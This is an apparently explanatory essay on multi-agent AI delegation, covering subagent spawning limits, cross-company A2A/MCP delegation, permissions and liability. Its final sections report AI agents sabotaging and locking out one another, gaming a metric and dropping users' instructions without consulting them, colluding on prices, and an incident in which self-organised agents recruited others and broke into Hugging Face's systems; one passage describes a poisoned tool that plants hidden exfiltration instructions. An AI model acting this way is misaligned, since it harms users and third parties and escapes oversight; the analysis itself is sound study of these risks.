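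SPELL programs get the least checking, although people limit which actions they can take, such as writing files. A faulty program also lasts only for one run. A role in Claude Code can be just as untested but stay in use for months, so a quick review of the file is probably more useful than it seems.

People may not be able to read everything they release, even when they formally decide to release it. At Anthropic, Claude writes so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. Engineers still review code, but an automated Claude reviewer now also reads each proposed change before it can merge. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

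## What do developers still decide when the model does the spawning?

A subagent may start work before anyone has read the role Claude wrote for it, but people can limit delegation beforehand. Spawning permissions control whether a model may start subagents, how deeply and widely it may do so, and with which tools. Related settings cover models, approvals and spending.

### The settings

The company that makes a product chooses the defaults. An administrator can tighten some of them for a whole organization, and a programmer or user can change most of the rest. For a comparison of twelve box suppliers, they might decide the following:

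| Setting | What it controls | Possible use in the supplier comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Spawning on or off | Whether the model can start subagents at all | Make the lead agent do every lookup itself |
| Nesting depth | How many layers of subagents can exist below the lead agent | Stop a price researcher from starting its own subagents |
| Number running at once | How much work happens in parallel | Look up three suppliers at a time |
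| Total number | How many subagents a session can start altogether | Allow twelve lookups and a few repeats |
| Tools | What each subagent can do | Let it read websites but not place orders |
| Models | How capable and expensive each subagent is | Use a cheap model for lookups |
| Permission prompts | Which actions wait for a person's approval | Ask before emailing a supplier |
| Budget | How much money or how many tokens a run can use | Stop at $5 |
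| Written instructions | When the model should delegate | Use subagents only on request |

The harness enforces all of these except the written instructions, which the model reads and may or may not follow.

Defaults differ widely between products. The next table compares those of Claude Code, OpenAI's Multi-agent interface and Codex. It draws on Anthropic's and OpenAI's November 2026 documentation for the first two, and on OpenAI's June description for Codex.

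| Default | Claude Code | OpenAI's Multi-agent interface | Codex (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spawning | On | Off until the programmer enables it | On, but only at the user's request |
| Layers of subagents | 3 | No fixed limit | 1 |
| Running at once | 20 | 3 | 6 |
| Total number | No limit | No fixed limit | No documented limit |
| Tools | The parent's, minus a few, unless a role restricts them | The same for every agent | The parent's, unless a role changes them |
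| Model | The parent's, unless Claude, a role or a setting names another | The same for every agent | The parent's, unless a role names another |

In Claude Code, a user can block the tool that starts subagents, a single role such as Explore, or subagents that run on a particular model. By default, though, the model Claude names when it starts a subagent overrides the one in the role's file. The box company's price checker could therefore run on an expensive model even if its file specifies a cheap one, unless the user forces the same model on every subagent.

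The limit of 20 also has gaps. Claude Code doesn't enforce it in sessions that use a high-effort mode called ultracode. It also doesn't check the limit when Claude resumes a finished subagent, so the number running can rise above 20. Workflows have separate limits, and a script that Claude writes can run dozens to hundreds of subagents, according to a weekly digest from Anthropic (2026).

When Claude reaches the limit, its next spawning call fails with an error that includes an instruction not to retry. Claude then does the work itself or asks the user to raise the limit, as Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.217* (2026) explains.

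### How three layers can hold 155 subagents

A limit on how many subagents run at once does not limit how many run in total. Suppose every agent starts five subagents, down to Claude Code's default of three layers. The total is

5 + 25 + 125 = 155.

With *b* subagents per agent and *d* layers, it is *b* + *b*² + … + *b*<sup>*d*</sup>. Five layers would hold 3,905.

The limit of 20 can still keep some of the 155 from ever starting, depending on when the agents make their calls. Suppose an agent waiting for its subagents counts as running. If the five agents in the first layer each try to start five more at once, only 15 of those 25 can start, and no slots remain for the third layer. The agents whose calls failed would do the work themselves, so the group might never grow much beyond 20. But if the agents in the first two layers start their subagents one at a time under the same settings, no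 more than 15 run at once, and all 155 eventually get a turn.

If each of the 155 read about 80,000 tokens, as much as a subagent that researches one supplier, the run would use about 12.4 million tokens. Running fewer at once would spread the same total over a longer time. OpenAI similarly warns that a greater depth in Codex can turn a broad instruction to delegate into repeated fan-out, and that the limit on simultaneous agents doesn't remove the risk to cost and predictability.

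A budget limits cost directly if it covers the subagents. Claude Code has an optional spending limit in dollars, but until July 21 the limit didn't stop subagents running in the background, according to *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026). Now, when spending reaches the limit, the harness stops them and doesn't start new ones.

*Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a token budget that all of a lead agent's subagents share. Its example budget of 100,000 tokens would run out during the second supplier lookup. Text that the model has already processed counts in full, although OpenAI charges 90% less for it, so agents that keep rereading a long context use up the budget quickly. OpenAI's Multi-agent interface offers less help with limiting usage, because programmers can't use its limit on tool calls together with subagents.

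### From a ban to a default

Before June 2026, a Claude Code subagent could not start another one. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents* quotes the old documentation, in which Anthropic justified the ban as a way to prevent infinite nesting. The changelog from Anthropic (2026) shows how quickly the rules then changed:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Layers of subagents by default |
|---|---|---|
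| Before June 10 | Only the lead agent can start subagents | 1 |
| June 10 | Subagents can start their own | 5 |
| July 17 | Anthropic adds a limit of 200 subagents per session | 5 |
| July 21 | Anthropic adds the limit of 20 at once and turns nesting off by default | 1 |
| July 24 | Anthropic turns nesting back on | 3 |
| August 7 | Anthropic drops the limit of 200 | 3 |

Within about six weeks, a user who never touched the settings went from one layer to five, back to one, and then to three.

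Anthropic presented the first version as provisional. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, announced nesting as "capped at depth=5 to start" and asked users for their opinion. Anthropic (2026) said in its notes for that week that the cap protected against "runaway concurrent trees". Users could not change it at first. The limit of 200 was meant to stop runaway delegation loops, but it also blocked new subagents in long sessions and lasted only three weeks.

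Anthropic changed the written instructions during the same period. From July 19, it told Claude not to start subagents unless the user asked for them or named a type, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.215* (2026). A request for thorough work, or a task with several parts, was no longer enough. Earlier that month, Anthropic had also made subagents less likely to pass their entire task to another subagent, which adds a layer and the cost of running it without dividing any work.

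### Are the settings where people now design?

Those who hold that people deliberately assemble these systems could cite these controls as evidence that people still design them. Developers no longer choose each subagent, but they choose how many layers there can be, how many subagents can work at once, and what each can access. The model can assemble only what those choices allow. Codex SDK, an unofficial guide for programmers, describes a similar division, in which software handles the structured parts and the prompt guides a delegation strategy that the model ultimately carries out.

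The history supports part of the argument. Anthropic's engineers clearly considered, tested and revised the limits. But their published reasons are about size. They wanted to prevent runaway trees, endless loops and a single message that starts an unlimited number of agents. None of those reasons helps decide whether a supplier comparison needs a subagent for import duties.

Even fairly strict limits leave a huge number of compositions open. Suppose again that there are three layers, but each agent can start anywhere from zero to five subagents. An agent in the second layer then has 6 options. An agent in the first layer can start up to five of these, each with any of the 6 arrangements below it. If their order doesn't matter, the number of ways to choose up to five items from *n* kinds, with repeats allowed, is the binomial coefficient C(*n* + 5, 5). Applying this layer by layer gives

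- C(6, 5) = 6 arrangements below an agent in the second layer,
- C(11, 5) = 462 below an agent in the first layer,
- C(467, 5) ≈ 181 billion below the lead agent.

There are 181 billion possible shapes for the tree, and each could have countless combinations of roles and instructions. A developer could test all 128 pairings of a model with a set of tools in a small pool like AOrchestra's, but could not test every possible tree.

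Tighter settings leave less to the model. With nesting off, the same limit of five subagents allows only 6 shapes. A Claude Code user can also start a session with a lead agent limited to listed roles, such as a price researcher and a contract reader. If the user wrote both roles in full, the model would mostly choose how often to call each one and what task to give it. So the argument is stronger for a developer who sets narrow limits for a known task than for one who leaves everything open.

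Developers can't always inspect what the model does within the limits. In OpenAI's interface, messages between agents are encrypted when they reach the programmer's application, including the task description in OpenAI's sample spawning call. The programmer can see that the lead agent started a subagent and what name it chose, but can't read the instructions it gave.

### Defaults and silent mistakes

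Many people probably never look at these settings. If the box company installs Claude Code and asks for a supplier comparison, the work runs under the three-layer limit that Anthropic chose for all its users. That limit may well be sensible, but nobody at the box company chose it for this task, and the next update could change it.

A user who tries to set a limit can also end up with the default. Claude Code ignores a misspelled field in a role's file without reporting an error. If someone tries to deny a subagent the tool for placing orders but misspells the field's name, the subagent keeps the tool. The misspelled field may appear in the debug log, but users are unlikely to look there unless they already suspect a problem.

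Some correctly written limits have no effect either. Claude Code enforces the list of permitted roles for a lead agent but ignores it in a subagent's definition. If nesting is on, a price-research subagent whose file permits only a "translator" subagent can therefore start subagents in any other role too.

### Instructions and withheld tools

Developers can tell a model not to do something, or they can remove its means of doing it. Claude Code takes the second approach at its depth limit, where a subagent normally has no tool for starting others and so can't exceed the limit by misreading an instruction. By contrast, OpenAI's sample message telling the model not to start subagents unless asked relies on the model to judge what counts as a request. OpenAI also adds its own instructions, which developers can't edit or remove, including a reminder to every agent that it can start subagents.

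Claude Code also has a guideline for workflow size that it doesn't enforce. Since July 24, the default has been to aim for fewer than 15 agents.

*Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, describes a Codex set-up with a harness limit of two subagents at once and a written instruction to reuse an existing subagent where practical. The post classes the two-subagent limit as a hard control. It classes written rules about how much conversation to copy into a subagent as advisory, because Codex has no setting for that.

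Anthropic also recommends a combination. In its example, a subagent can query a database but must not change it. The subagent is instructed to refuse any request to change data. In case it tries anyway, the harness runs a small program, called a hook, before each command. The hook blocks any command that contains a word such as "DELETE".

This is safer than the instruction alone, but it has weak points. Anthropic publishes two versions of the program, and the shorter one doesn't check for "REPLACE" and "MERGE", which can also change data. On macOS and Linux, the program blocks nothing unless the user makes it executable. If the role comes from a plugin, Claude Code ignores the hook in the role's file for security reasons, so only the instruction remains.

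Withholding a tool prevents an action only if no other tool can perform it. Anthropic's sample "no-writes" role lacks the tools for writing and editing files, but it can still run shell commands, which can also change files unless another rule prevents it. Agents have also formed groups even where developers had switched delegation off, so withholding the spawning tool does not rule out every group.

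### Access that subagents inherit

A permission that seems reasonable for one agent can spread to many. Claude Code's harness withholds a few tools from every subagent, such as the one for asking the user a question, and gives background subagents only some of the built-in tools. But background subagents keep everything from tool servers, which are programs, often run by other companies, that offer tools or data to any agent that connects.

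Suppose the box company has connected Claude to its purchasing system through such a server. The twelve subagents that look up prices can also call the tool for placing orders, unless their roles prevent them. In OpenAI's interface, all agents share the same tools, so the programmer can't withhold the ordering tool from the subagents alone.

The risk grows with the number of agents. If each agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of placing an order by mistake, and these chances were independent, a single agent would make this mistake in 0.1% of runs. With 155 subagents, the chance that at least one of them does is

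1 − 0.999<sup>155</sup> ≈ 14%.

The user could catch the mistaken order at a permission prompt, but subagents inherit the permission rules too. If the user has told Claude Code to skip prompts, every subagent skips them, even if its own role calls for more caution. Codex also applies the user's current approval choices to each new subagent, even if the file defining its role sets different ones. When a background subagent in Claude Code asks for permission and the user grants it for the rest of the session, the lead agent and all the other subagents get that permission too.

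A person may not be asked for approval at all. On August 14, Anthropic (2026) made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans. In this mode, a model called a classifier decides whether risky actions are acceptable, without asking the user. It checks each subagent before launch, the subagent's tool calls as it works, and its report at the end. This is more checking than most users would do for 155 subagents, but it also shifts another decision from a person to a model.

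Developers can limit what each subagent has access to. In Claude Code, they can list the exact tools for each role, or connect a tool server to one role only. The box company could give a single ordering subagent access to the purchasing system, but not the lead agent or the price researchers. Developers also have to check whether other settings widen that access. For instance, if they give a price researcher a memory that lasts between sessions, Claude Code also turns on the researcher's tools for writing and editing files.

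### Designing by setting limits

A defender can reply that people design many things by setting limits. An elevator company doesn't choose which passengers ride together, but it still designs the elevator, in part by setting a maximum load and testing at that load. Likewise, a company that gives its buyers a spending limit has made a deliberate choice about purchasing, even though it leaves each order to them.

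This reply works well for anything the limits can guarantee. If no agent has a tool or any other way to place orders, no agent in any of the 181 billion trees will order boxes. If the budget covers every subagent, no tree will cost much more than the company agreed to pay. A developer can establish both without knowing which tree the model will choose.

The elevator analogy works less well for the division of labor. Passengers can stand almost anywhere without affecting whether the elevator works, but a supplier comparison depends on which subagent does what. Two trees of subagents with the same shape, tools and cost can differ in whether any subagent checks the delivery times, and any limit on depth, number or spending that allows one tree also allows the other. A developer could require that check in written instructions, but would then be designing part of the composition directly and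 relying on the model to follow the instructions.

Spawning permissions therefore fit the weak reading of premise 4, in which people choose only the aims and limits. They fit the strong reading only when the limits leave the model little to arrange. Whether someone who sets wider limits counts as the designer of what the model builds within them is a separate question.

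## What happens when an agent delegates to another company's agent?

Spawning permissions cover only the agents that run in one harness. When an agent delegates work to another company's agent, the work runs in that company's harness, under its limits. The box company could allow only one layer of subagents and still cause a second and third layer to form in another company's system, without any company breaking its own rules.

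### Two kinds of connection

An agent usually communicates with another company's software through a shared protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, so that companies don't have to write custom code for each pairing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to a tool server. The server lists its tools and describes each one's input and output, and the agent calls them much as it would call a tool in its own harness. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects an agent to a remote agent, which accepts a task and decides how to complete it.

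*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a restaurant and urgently needs an ingredient. The agent uses MCP to read the restaurant's own inventory system and A2A to ask a supplier's agent for the ingredient. The supplier's agent can take several turns to handle the request and can suggest a substitute if the ingredient is unavailable.

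The same system can offer both kinds of connection, so a tool that looks like a simple lookup may have an agent behind it. The two are also becoming more alike, because the July 2026 version of MCP added an extension for long-running tasks (Copes, 2026, *MCP is now stateless*).

| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| What it connects | An agent to tools and data | An agent to another agent |
| Who started it | Anthropic, November 2024 | Google, April 2025 |
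| Who governs it | Agentic AI Foundation | Linux Foundation from June 2025, its Agentic AI Foundation since August 2026 |
| Milestone in 2026 | Fifth version, July | First stable version, March |
| Reported adoption | Over 400 million downloads a month of its programming kits | Over 150 supporting organizations |

The Linux Foundation is a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Its Agentic AI Foundation began in December 2025 with fewer than 40 members and had more than 250 by August 2026, according to AlgeriaTech News. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all back it, so no single company controls either protocol.

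Neither adoption figure measures the number of delegated tasks. The download figure comes from Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), and automated systems can download the same kit many times a day. A company can also support a standard without using it much. Still, there are some large deployments. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes one at Huawei, whose operating system assistant, Celia, uses A2A to hand long tasks to agents inside apps.

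Delegation between different companies' agents may still be uncommon. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, describes agents that negotiate with suppliers for Walmart and with carriers for freight companies. In both cases, the agents still negotiate mostly with humans.

### One delegation, step by step

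Suppose the box company wants to send a buyer to visit the supplier whose terms are in Polish. The company's travel agent, which is an AI agent, needs to book flights and a hotel, and another firm, a travel agency, offers a booking agent. With A2A, the delegation would go roughly like this:

1. **Discovery.** The agency publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists the booking agent's skills, its address and its security requirements. The travel agent might find the card in a public catalog, in a list that the box company maintains, or at an address that somebody entered by hand. A2A has no single global registry.
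2. **Authentication.** The travel agent identifies itself by whatever method the card specifies. If the card carries a digital signature, the travel agent can also check that nobody has altered it.
3. **Task.** The travel agent sends a message with the dates, the destination and the budget. The booking agent can answer a simple question directly, but a longer job becomes a task with its own identifier.
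4. **Progress.** The booking agent reports the state of the task as it works. It can pause to ask for missing information, such as the name on the buyer's passport, or for authorization.
5. **Result.** The booking agent returns what it has produced, in this case an itinerary and tickets.

The travel agent does not learn how the booking agent did any of this. According to an explainer from the Agentic AI Foundation, a caller does not get the remote agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. The designers intended this, and an early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* states the aim of letting agents cooperate "without needing access to each other's internal state". Businesses also have good reasons to keep these details private. The agency, for example, may not want to reveal its instructions or suppliers. The arrangement also fits Drexler's definition of a service,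 which does not specify how the system works inside.

The travel agent therefore can't tell whether the booking agent worked alone, started twelve subagents or passed the job to a third company. It may not be able to tell whether the work is correct, either. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that A2A has no standard place for proof that a remote agent has done its task, so a caller accepts a task marked as completed. The paper was written a month before A2A's first stable version, which added signed cards. A signed card still doesn't show whether the hotel has a room, so the travel agent would have to check with the hotel.

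### Who could list the whole chain?

Suppose the booking agent in turn calls a payment service and asks a second model, run by yet another company, to interpret the airline's refund rules.

| Link | Who chose it | Who can see it by default |
|---|---|---|
| Box company to travel agent | An employee who installed the agent | The box company |
| Travel agent to booking agent | The travel agent, after reading several Agent Cards | The box company and the agency |
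| Booking agent to payment service | The agency's developers, in advance | The agency and the payment service |
| Booking agent to second model | The booking agent, during the task | The agency and the model's provider |

The box company sees an itinerary and a charge, but not the last two links in the chain. The agency sees the most, because it knows its client and both of its suppliers. But if the second model's provider sends the refund rules to a translation service, the agency won't know the whole chain either. Unless the companies agree to share their records, perhaps nobody could list every model that worked on the trip.

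The box company could restrict its travel agent to a short list of approved booking agents, just as developers give a lead agent a fixed pool of models. That would settle the second link but not the other two.

This is a problem even for the weak reading of premise 4, under which people choose only the aims and limits. With spawning permissions, one developer or user can at least set a limit that applies to every subagent. Here the box company sets a budget, while the agency and the payment service each set their own rules, so nobody chooses the combination of limits.

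Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents by how much control any one organization has over them. Under singular governance, one organization can log, test or stop every agent. Under federated governance, several organizations accept common rules, such as the terms of a marketplace. Open environments have no shared authority. The trip to Poland would be federated if every company in the chain had joined the same booking platform, and open if the travel agent had found the booking agent in a public catalog.

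A company can move from one type of system to another without noticing. If it builds an agent to deal with human suppliers, and a supplier then starts using an agent of its own, the system includes an agent that the company does not govern. Reid and colleagues warn that companies may wrongly treat such a system as entirely their own.

Delegating to another company's agent affects even basic controls, such as the ability to stop work. Within one organization, stopping a lead agent can also stop its subagents, if the developers have built the harness that way. But if a box company's travel agent delegates to a travel agency's booking agent, the box company can stop only its own agent directly. It has to ask the agency to stop the booking agent, which may already have paid.

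### Permissions passed along the chain

Of the two models, only the booking agent needs permission to spend money. But if the second model's answer about refunds includes "upgrade the passenger to a flexible business fare" and the booking agent treats this as an instruction, the second model has in effect spent money without permission. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. According to Reid and colleagues, language models are especially prone to it because their training generally does not teach them to question the authority behind an instruction.

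One remedy is to narrow permissions at each step. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a digital token to which each agent in the chain can add restrictions before passing it on. If *P*<sub>0</sub> is the set of actions the box company originally permits and *R*<sub>*i*</sub> is the set that the restriction added at step *i* allows, then after *n* steps an agent can do only what is in

*P*<sub>*n*</sub> = *P*<sub>0</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>2</sub> ∩ … ∩ *R*<sub>*n*</sub>.

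The set of permissions can shrink or stay the same with each delegation, but it can't grow. The box company might permit travel bookings up to $900. The travel agent could limit this to flights and hotels on three particular dates, and the booking agent could pass on permission for a single charge of $640. The second model would get permission only to read the refund rules.

A permission can also go out of date. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorizes its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. While the agent spends several days negotiating with a seller's agent, somebody at the company notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The purchasing agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. If the deal were inside one company, staff could probably reverse the order. But the seller is another company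 and may already be allocating stock, so the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

The agent could have prevented this by checking its authority again just before committing to the deal. The marketplace could also have helped with a cooling-off period, but that would slow down every purchase, including the great majority that nobody wants to cancel.

Even perfect permissions don't ensure a good decision, because the booking agent could stay within every limit and still book the buyer a flight to the wrong Polish city.

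### When the description stays the same but the service changes

The travel agent can check the signature on an Agent Card to confirm that the card is intact, but this reveals nothing about the system the card describes. The agency could switch to a cheaper model, rewrite the booking agent's instructions or replace the service that interprets refund rules, and the card would still be accurate. A company that updates its own agents knows when to retest them, but the box company may not find out about a change at the agency until a booking goes wrong.

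The delegating company also can't easily test the whole chain in advance, because it doesn't control the other companies' agents and can't copy them into a test environment. Reid and colleagues suggest that it could build imitations of them, but the results would depend on guesses about how the real ones work. They prefer joint tests in a shared environment, which require the companies to know in advance who will be in the chain. That is realistic for members of a booking platform, but much less so for agents that find each other through a public catalog.

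Some changes are malicious. Many agents may rely on the same public tool server, such as one that provides translations. Reid and colleagues describe how an attacker could contribute an update that looks routine. The tool still returns correct translations but adds hidden instructions, such as to send a copy of the agent's context to a certain address. One agent obeys, while another summarizes the response for a partner company's agent and passes on the instructions too.

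If publishers sign their tools, an agent can check where a new version came from. That would expose a forged update, but not a harmful one from an attacker who controls the publisher's systems. The agent therefore also has to treat whatever a tool returns as information, not instructions, as Claude Code does with reports from subagents.

An AI model may have written the tool. Reid and colleagues cite research on MCP servers from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. So a model may choose a tool that another model wrote, based on a description that a model may also have written.

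Even an unchanged description can cause trouble if the two companies read it differently. In another of the Australian report's examples, a buyer's agent orders coffee with the quantity "18" and the delivery date "03-07-2026", meaning 18 bags on March 7. The supplier's agent reads this as 18 crates on July 3. Both agents used the same form correctly, and neither had a reason to ask for clarification.

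### Who is responsible for a mistake?

Suppose the second model misreads the refund rules, the booking agent buys a ticket that can't be changed, and the supplier then postpones the meeting. The box company loses $640. It has no contract with that model's provider and may not know the provider exists.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability should follow the contracts. The box company would claim the money from the agency, which would claim it from the model's provider. The agency could not avoid liability by blaming its subcontractor. Companies already deal with each other this way, and the box company wouldn't need to know the whole chain. But every link would need a contract, including links to subcontractors that an agent chose a few seconds earlier.

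The agency would also have to check the second model's work and sign a report on it. The box company would not check the model itself, only the signature and whether the agency is a competent checker. If the model misreads 2% of refund rules and the agency catches 90% of these mistakes, 0.2% of bookings still contain one. The signature doesn't reduce this any further. In a chain with ten such links, if the mistakes are independent and nobody catches them later, the share of bookings with at least one is

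1 − 0.998<sup>10</sup> ≈ 2%.

Reid and colleagues similarly argue that a company's signature on a record of what an agent did shows that the company stands by the record, but doesn't prove that the record is true.

Each company also keeps its own logs. To reconstruct what happened, an investigator has to match the box company's entry for a task with the agency's and the provider's, which is difficult unless they use common identifiers. Even complete records may not settle the question, because the loss may have come from a combination of steps that were each reasonable. For example, the travel agent might not have mentioned that the meeting could move, the booking agent might have preferred the cheapest fare, and the second model might have given a correct but unclear answer.

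Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" to keep responsibility from becoming diluted in a long chain of delegation. These are points where an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. An agent has no money of its own, so the company behind it would have to accept the liability. If the agency accepted it, the agency would refund the $640 no matter who made the mistake.

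This seems the most practical of their proposals, partly because of its side effects. A company that can't list the agents it depends on would struggle to estimate what such a promise might cost, so it would probably restrict which agents its own agent may call. People would then choose more of the agents in the chain.

The other option, asking a person, works only if that person can make a real decision. Tomašev and colleagues warn against adding people to a delegation chain merely to take the blame. A clerk who has to approve hundreds of bookings a day will soon approve them without reading them, and would still be held responsible for the trip to Poland.

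Reid and colleagues leave the legal questions to lawmakers and legal scholars. They note that current law requires identifying a person or organization that had an obligation, and that there may be none when many acceptable actions together cause harm.

### Which of these proposals exist?

Businesses can already use much of what the trip to Poland requires, but the parts that deal with trust and responsibility are mostly missing.

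| Function | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agent Cards, tasks and progress messages | In use through A2A |
| Signed Agent Cards | In A2A since March |
| Proof that a person authorized an agent's payment | In use |
| Identities for agents that any company can check | Technical standards exist, but no widely trusted issuer |
| Reputation scores that resist fake identities | Not deployed |
| Permissions that narrow at each step of a chain | Suitable types of token exist, but their use in agent protocols is a proposal |
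| Proof of completed work as part of an A2A task | Proposal |
| Liability firebreaks | Proposal |

Payments are the most developed part. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026, according to Reid and colleagues. Customers of two large banks can authorize an agent to make purchases, and the shop and the banks can see that an agent made them. Google and PayPal are working on a protocol called AP2, in which a customer signs permission to spend up to a set amount. This limits how much the box company can lose on a bad booking. But AP2 does not check whether the booking agent did its job, and it has no built-in way to hold the money until somebody has checked.

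Tomašev and colleagues sketch how A2A could fill this gap. A task would include a field that specifies what evidence the caller wants, such as a signed test log, and the remote agent would have to decline the task if it couldn't supply that evidence. The lead agent would also keep dividing a task until somebody could verify each part. For example, it would ask for "a hotel under $150 within a mile of the factory" instead of "a pleasant hotel" for the buyer. They present these additions as illustrations and have not built them, and they accept that this much checking might not be worthwhile for short, simple tasks.

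Verifying an agent's identity may be the hardest part, because it depends more on cooperation than on technology. Reid and colleagues compare the situation with that of Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues the certificates websites need for secure connections. Nothing similar exists for agents, and no organization has both the standing and the funding to create it. Without reliable identities, reputation scores don't help much, since an agent with a bad record can return under a new name or create fake customers to rate it highly.

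For now, the box company's most dependable protections are therefore the ones it can apply itself. It can approve a few booking agents in advance, limit how much the travel agent can spend, and have an employee confirm any nonrefundable ticket.

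## Can groups of agents form that nobody planned?

Agents can end up in a group without anyone choosing it, because they share a computer, sell in the same market or get stuck on the same kind of problem. The box company's travel agent, by contrast, chooses whom to work with when it passes a job to another firm's booking agent.

### Abilities and goals that no member has

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "emergent agency" for groups that come to act like an agent in their own right. It calls a behavior emergent if a group shows it and no member does when viewed alone. Twelve subagents looking up more prices than one could doesn't count, because each subagent is also looking up prices when viewed alone.

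A group may have abilities or goals that its members lack. For example, a single termite can't build a mound, but a colony can. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Hammond and colleagues attribute a goal to something only when this helps predict its behavior. An observer who assumes the goal of building a mound can predict much of what the colony will do, but little of what one termite will do next.

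Their examples for AI resemble Drexler's services. One system might plan research, another predict the properties of molecules and a third make chemicals. Together they could develop a dangerous compound that none of them could develop alone. A goal could emerge similarly on a social network. Each moderation bot might only filter posts or try to keep users interested, but together the bots could push users' political views in one direction.

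In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. Since then, researchers have put separately instructed agents together to see what they do, and a group has formed by itself at OpenAI.

### Three copies with conflicting instructions

Anthropic tested what happens when agents with different instructions interfere with each other. Researchers told three copies of the same model to move one shared program from Python to another language, but gave each copy a different target language. Each copy had its own virtual machine, the program ran on a fourth, and none of the copies knew about the others at first. Each episode lasted four hours, and the researchers ran 120 episodes with each model.

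Anthropic modeled the set-up on behavior it had seen in real use. At the box company, three managers could each ask an agent to rewrite the ordering system without telling the other two.

The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, whichever model they ran on. They sabotaged each other's work, locked each other out and disguised their own programs. Episodes ended when one agent shut the others out, when all but one gave up, or when all three called a truce and agreed on a solution.

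Agents running Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of their episodes. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview usually settled within two hours, either by truce or by force.

The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because it reflects only how episodes ended. In some episodes, one agent won by force, then restored the others' access and made peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at cooperating, and that they can use force faster.

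A truce also didn't always give people what they wanted. Agents that made peace often apologized, removed their sabotage and asked for a person to step in. But in several Mythos 5 episodes, they held a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for metrics that would seem neutral but favor Rust. The losers then accepted the result and abandoned their own instructions without consulting the users who had given them.

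### Sellers that stop competing

Anthropic also had groups of three to eight agents sell the same product. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximize its own profit. In theory, such sellers undercut each other until the price is close to their cost. But when the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

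Agents that sell the same product can have a reason to keep prices high without being instructed to cooperate. Suppose three sellers pay $10 for a product, all charge $16 and share one sale per round equally. Each earns $2 per round. A seller that cuts its price to $15 gets the whole sale and earns $5, but if the others respond by selling at cost from then on, it earns nothing more. Over ten rounds, it would earn $5 by cutting its price, compared with $20 by keeping it at $16. A seller that expects this response earns more by keeping its price high as long as at least three rounds remain, including the current one.

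*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found collusion less often in a similar game with three sellers, ten rounds and public messages. A run counted as collusion if prices kept rising or stayed at least 1.5 times the cost. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions and in none of five when the instructions also recommended long-term thinking. When the researchers added a patient, reward-seeking personality, it happened in three of five.

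There were too few runs to show that the personality made the difference. If three of the last ten runs were going to end in collusion whatever the prompt, all three would fall into the same group of five about 17% of the time. A high price also doesn't prove that the sellers had reached an understanding.

In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, three agents shared a graphics processor. Together they needed 30 hours of computing, but only 20 hours were cheap. An agent that had finished part of its job could move another to the front of the queue. The first agent did this in four of six trials and always picked the third agent, sometimes explaining that it was making an ally. The third agent usually returned the favor. When favors were free, these two tended to use up the cheap hours, and the second agent couldn't finish. When each favor carried an $80 fee, the alliance was temporary.

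The order of the queue helps explain the choice of ally. The second agent was already next, so moving it to the front would have changed nothing.

### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 of them began communicating on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 later took part in a break-in to the systems of Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts the models HuggingGPT used.

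OpenAI let three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, investigate how the agents had behaved. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they examined the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of them recalls expecting to find either a single agent behind everything or a test that used several agents together.

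About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other things, and did not plan to release it.

Agents usually joined after getting stuck. The test has 898 tasks, and 198 of them (22%) had never been solved by any model. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board, which made an unsolved task nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of all the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI also found that agents that could work longer were more likely to join.

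### How the agents divided the work

The agent that started the main message board was seeking help with an impossible task. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent gave it a file of notes, and the second agent became a coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. The coordinator also appointed recruiters, which looked for volunteers among agents with little budget left.

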